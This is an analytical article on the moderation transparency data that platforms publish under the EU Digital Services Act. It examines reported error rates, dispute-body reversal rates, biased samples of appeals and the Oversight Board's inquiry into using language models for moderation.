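Outsiders can check whether a platform's figures agree without seeing any posts. Sekwenz and colleagues did this for Instagram, whose first report under the Act gave a total of 76.3 million removals but listed categories that added up to only 4.9 million. Most of the other 71.4 million were probably spam, which had no row in the first report and made up 29.6 million of the 37.0 million removals in the second.

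Trujillo and colleagues compared the public database with the first reports to use the common template, which cover the second half of 2025. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, the figures from Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest roughly matched. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but only 0.17 million appear in the database. X recorded almost all its decisions in the database as made without automation and on the day the user created the content, which is hard to believe. The platforms may be counting different things, so these mismatches don't show which figure is wrong.

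The error rates need even more caution. If a platform calculated its accuracy, precision and recall from the same posts, the three figures reveal what share *v* of those posts were violations:

*v* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

The last column applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
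|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% at most |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145%, which is impossible |

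Facebook's recall of 0.52 is far lower than TikTok's but probably more informative. About 96% of the posts behind TikTok's figures would have to be violations, so they can't be a random sample of what people post there. If they were posts that someone had already flagged, TikTok's recall leaves out every violation that nobody noticed. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% only because violations are so rare.

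Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of posts. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its automated tools caught between one and two of every 1,000 violations in users' content. The recall it reported for advertisements was 0.9996, so YouTube probably measured the two differently.

The figures by language are also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. On most platforms, a Slovak speaker therefore can't check whether moderation is worse in Slovak.

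Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that neither the Act nor the template specifies what a platform must calculate accuracy from, so platforms can calculate it differently. A platform could use a random sample of decisions that people review again. It could also use the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, in which case granting fewer appeals would raise its reported accuracy.

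### What the dispute bodies found

According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves since the Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

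Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives more detail about one of these bodies, for the year to March 2026. It made about 10,300 decisions, but saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. It overturned the platform in 59% of those:

| Type of dispute | Cases in which it reviewed content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
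| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The rates also differ by policy. The centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation.

In the other 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, the platform didn't provide the content and the user won by default. Counting defaults would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but defaults show only that platforms didn't cooperate. Press coverage can blur the difference between defaults and other reversals. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gives the reversal rate in the centre's previous report as more than three-quarters. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* makes clear that this rate includes defaults.

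Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any human-rights exceptions the platform applies. Its reversal rates therefore show how well platforms apply their rules, not whether the rules are good.

Winning a case may not change anything either. The centre decided more than 1,000 disputes brought by three civil-society groups about content that platforms had left up. It knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out the decision.

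### Why appeals are a biased sample

A high reversal rate doesn't mean that a platform makes a lot of mistakes. Here are two invented platforms that each remove 100,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 980 | 980 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 29% | 29% |

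Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users rarely appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or don't expect it to help. Both platforms have the same reversal rate. The real reversal rate for internal appeals, 30%, is also compatible with very different error rates.

Independent dispute bodies see an even less typical set of cases, because many of the disputes come from organisations that look for clear violations. Three civil-society groups account for nearly half of the decisions in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content that a platform had left up, and they won 68% of their cases. Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram around a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match, and won all 20 of those in which the centre had reviewed the content. These results show that enforcement failed in these cases, but not how often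 it fails overall.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a better use for this evidence. Successful appeals can't show how many mistakes a platform made, but they do set a minimum. If *R* is the number of removals that the platform reversed, and at most a share *ε* of those reversals were unjustified or made for reasons such as goodwill, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

The number of justified reversals on appeal is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, no matter who appeals. Suppose a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrongful, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrongful. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

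Users' reports set a similar minimum for missed violations. If the same platform later confirms 140,000 reported violations that it had left up, its recall can't be above 88%, even if all its removals were correct. The 88% limit holds only if the million removals include every violation that the platform removed by any method.

A low number of reversals proves nothing, because a platform can reduce it by rejecting more appeals. The reviewers who decide appeals may also misapply the policy in the same way as the original system. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on real records, and they warn that it can't detect discrimination. Outsiders also can't use the method to enforce a target under the Digital Services Act, because the Act doesn't require platforms to set one in advance.

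### The Oversight Board's inquiry into language models

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board announced an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system. It asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a person should take over, how to prevent bias and invented output, and how to test the systems and handle appeals. The Board promised a report with guidance for the whole industry but had not published it by early December 2026.

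Confidential access could be very valuable if the Board can choose its own sample of posts and see the thresholds and instructions Meta uses. The announcement doesn't specify whether the Board can do either. If Meta chose the posts, the Board might learn a lot about how the system works without learning much about how often it fails.

Readers can't check the Board's conclusions when they rest on confidential evidence. There is no reason to assume the Board would hide bad results, since it has overruled Meta many times. In March, Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to audit its models regularly on their actual performance and to publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The Board's own report should meet the same standard by including error rates for each language and explaining how the Board obtained them.

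Some of the public comments suggest specific tests. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video, captioned "6 million" and a juice box emoji, of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The emoji refers to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell is also concerned that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers. The Board could test for this by giving Meta's system the same post from an account with 200 followers and from one with two million.

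### What ECNL and EFF recommend

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which published Wisniak's report, thinks language models are best used to support moderators rather than remove posts. The models could sort simple cases, offer second opinions, explain decisions to users and find systematic errors. Wisniak would let models sort appeals but not decide them.

A model that puts an appeal at the back of a queue nobody finishes has in effect decided the appeal, much as Meta's systems did with the reports about the Scottish councillor's video. Wisniak's rule therefore needs a deadline by which a person must look at every case.

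Wisniak also wants people affected by moderation to help design and test the systems, and warns that selective performance figures can hide failures in practice. When a platform uses another company's model, it may be unclear which company has to fix errors. Relying on a few companies' models can also spread the same values across many platforms, which ECNL calls an ["algorithmic monoculture"](). An audit of one platform's policy wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to compare decisions across platforms.

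York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations on behalf of EFF. Besides human decisions on appeals, EFF wants companies to

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, in languages with little training data and against marginalised groups
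- assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same principles

EFF's other two recommendations are that governments should not pass laws that require automated moderation, even indirectly, and should not dictate how platforms design their services in order to favour or suppress particular speech.

EFF is right that the state shouldn't choose which opinions an audit protects. But a company that audits itself can choose samples and definitions that make it look good, and the platforms' first common reports show how much these choices affect the results. A law could require a random sample and a fixed definition of recall without telling the platform what to remove. The demand that automation never replace human moderators is harder to defend for obvious spam, where a wrongful removal usually does little harm and an appeal can correct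 it.

### Do platforms have good reasons to withhold data?

Platforms have often refused to give details about automated moderation, or have made misleading statements about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The usual reasons for withholding data are privacy, cost and the risk that people will use the data to evade moderation.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish removed posts, since some contain home addresses or intimate pictures, and publishing them would repeat the harm that the removal was meant to stop. Platforms could still publish error rates, which identify nobody, and let approved researchers examine sensitive posts on a secure system without copying them. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold content from a review that the user requested. Meta provided Appeals Centre Europe with the content in fewer than 100 of more than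 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. In some cases, platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the content.

The risk of evasion depends on what a platform discloses. A spammer who knows the exact threshold or has a copy of the classifier can adjust a message until it passes. Knowing the classifier's precision in Polish doesn't help the spammer. Recall is more sensitive, because abusive users could learn from a very low figure which language to write in. But they can also learn this by posting, and the people they abuse have a stronger claim to know. A platform could publish recall a few months late, after it has had time to make improvements.

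Cost is a serious objection to measuring every rule in every language very precisely. Wei and colleagues point out that an excessive reporting burden would interfere with companies' freedom to conduct a business, which European law protects. But the 2.3 million reviews in the earlier example equal only about 1% of the 228 million actions that Facebook and Instagram reported taking on their own initiative in the European Union in the second half of 2025.

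A less precise audit would take far less work. With a margin of error of one percentage point instead of 0.2, each sample needs about 380 reviews, and all 240 need about 91,000. One person could do that in less than two years, and the audit would easily distinguish a language in which 1% of removals are wrongful from one in which 10% are. Agarwal and colleagues' method takes even less work because platforms already have the numbers of removals and successful appeals.

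Fear of embarrassment may matter more than any of these reasons. If a company publishes a target, outsiders can see when it misses, so it will be tempted to choose an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the targets they use internally. A regulator would then need access to the internal targets to check that they match the published ones.
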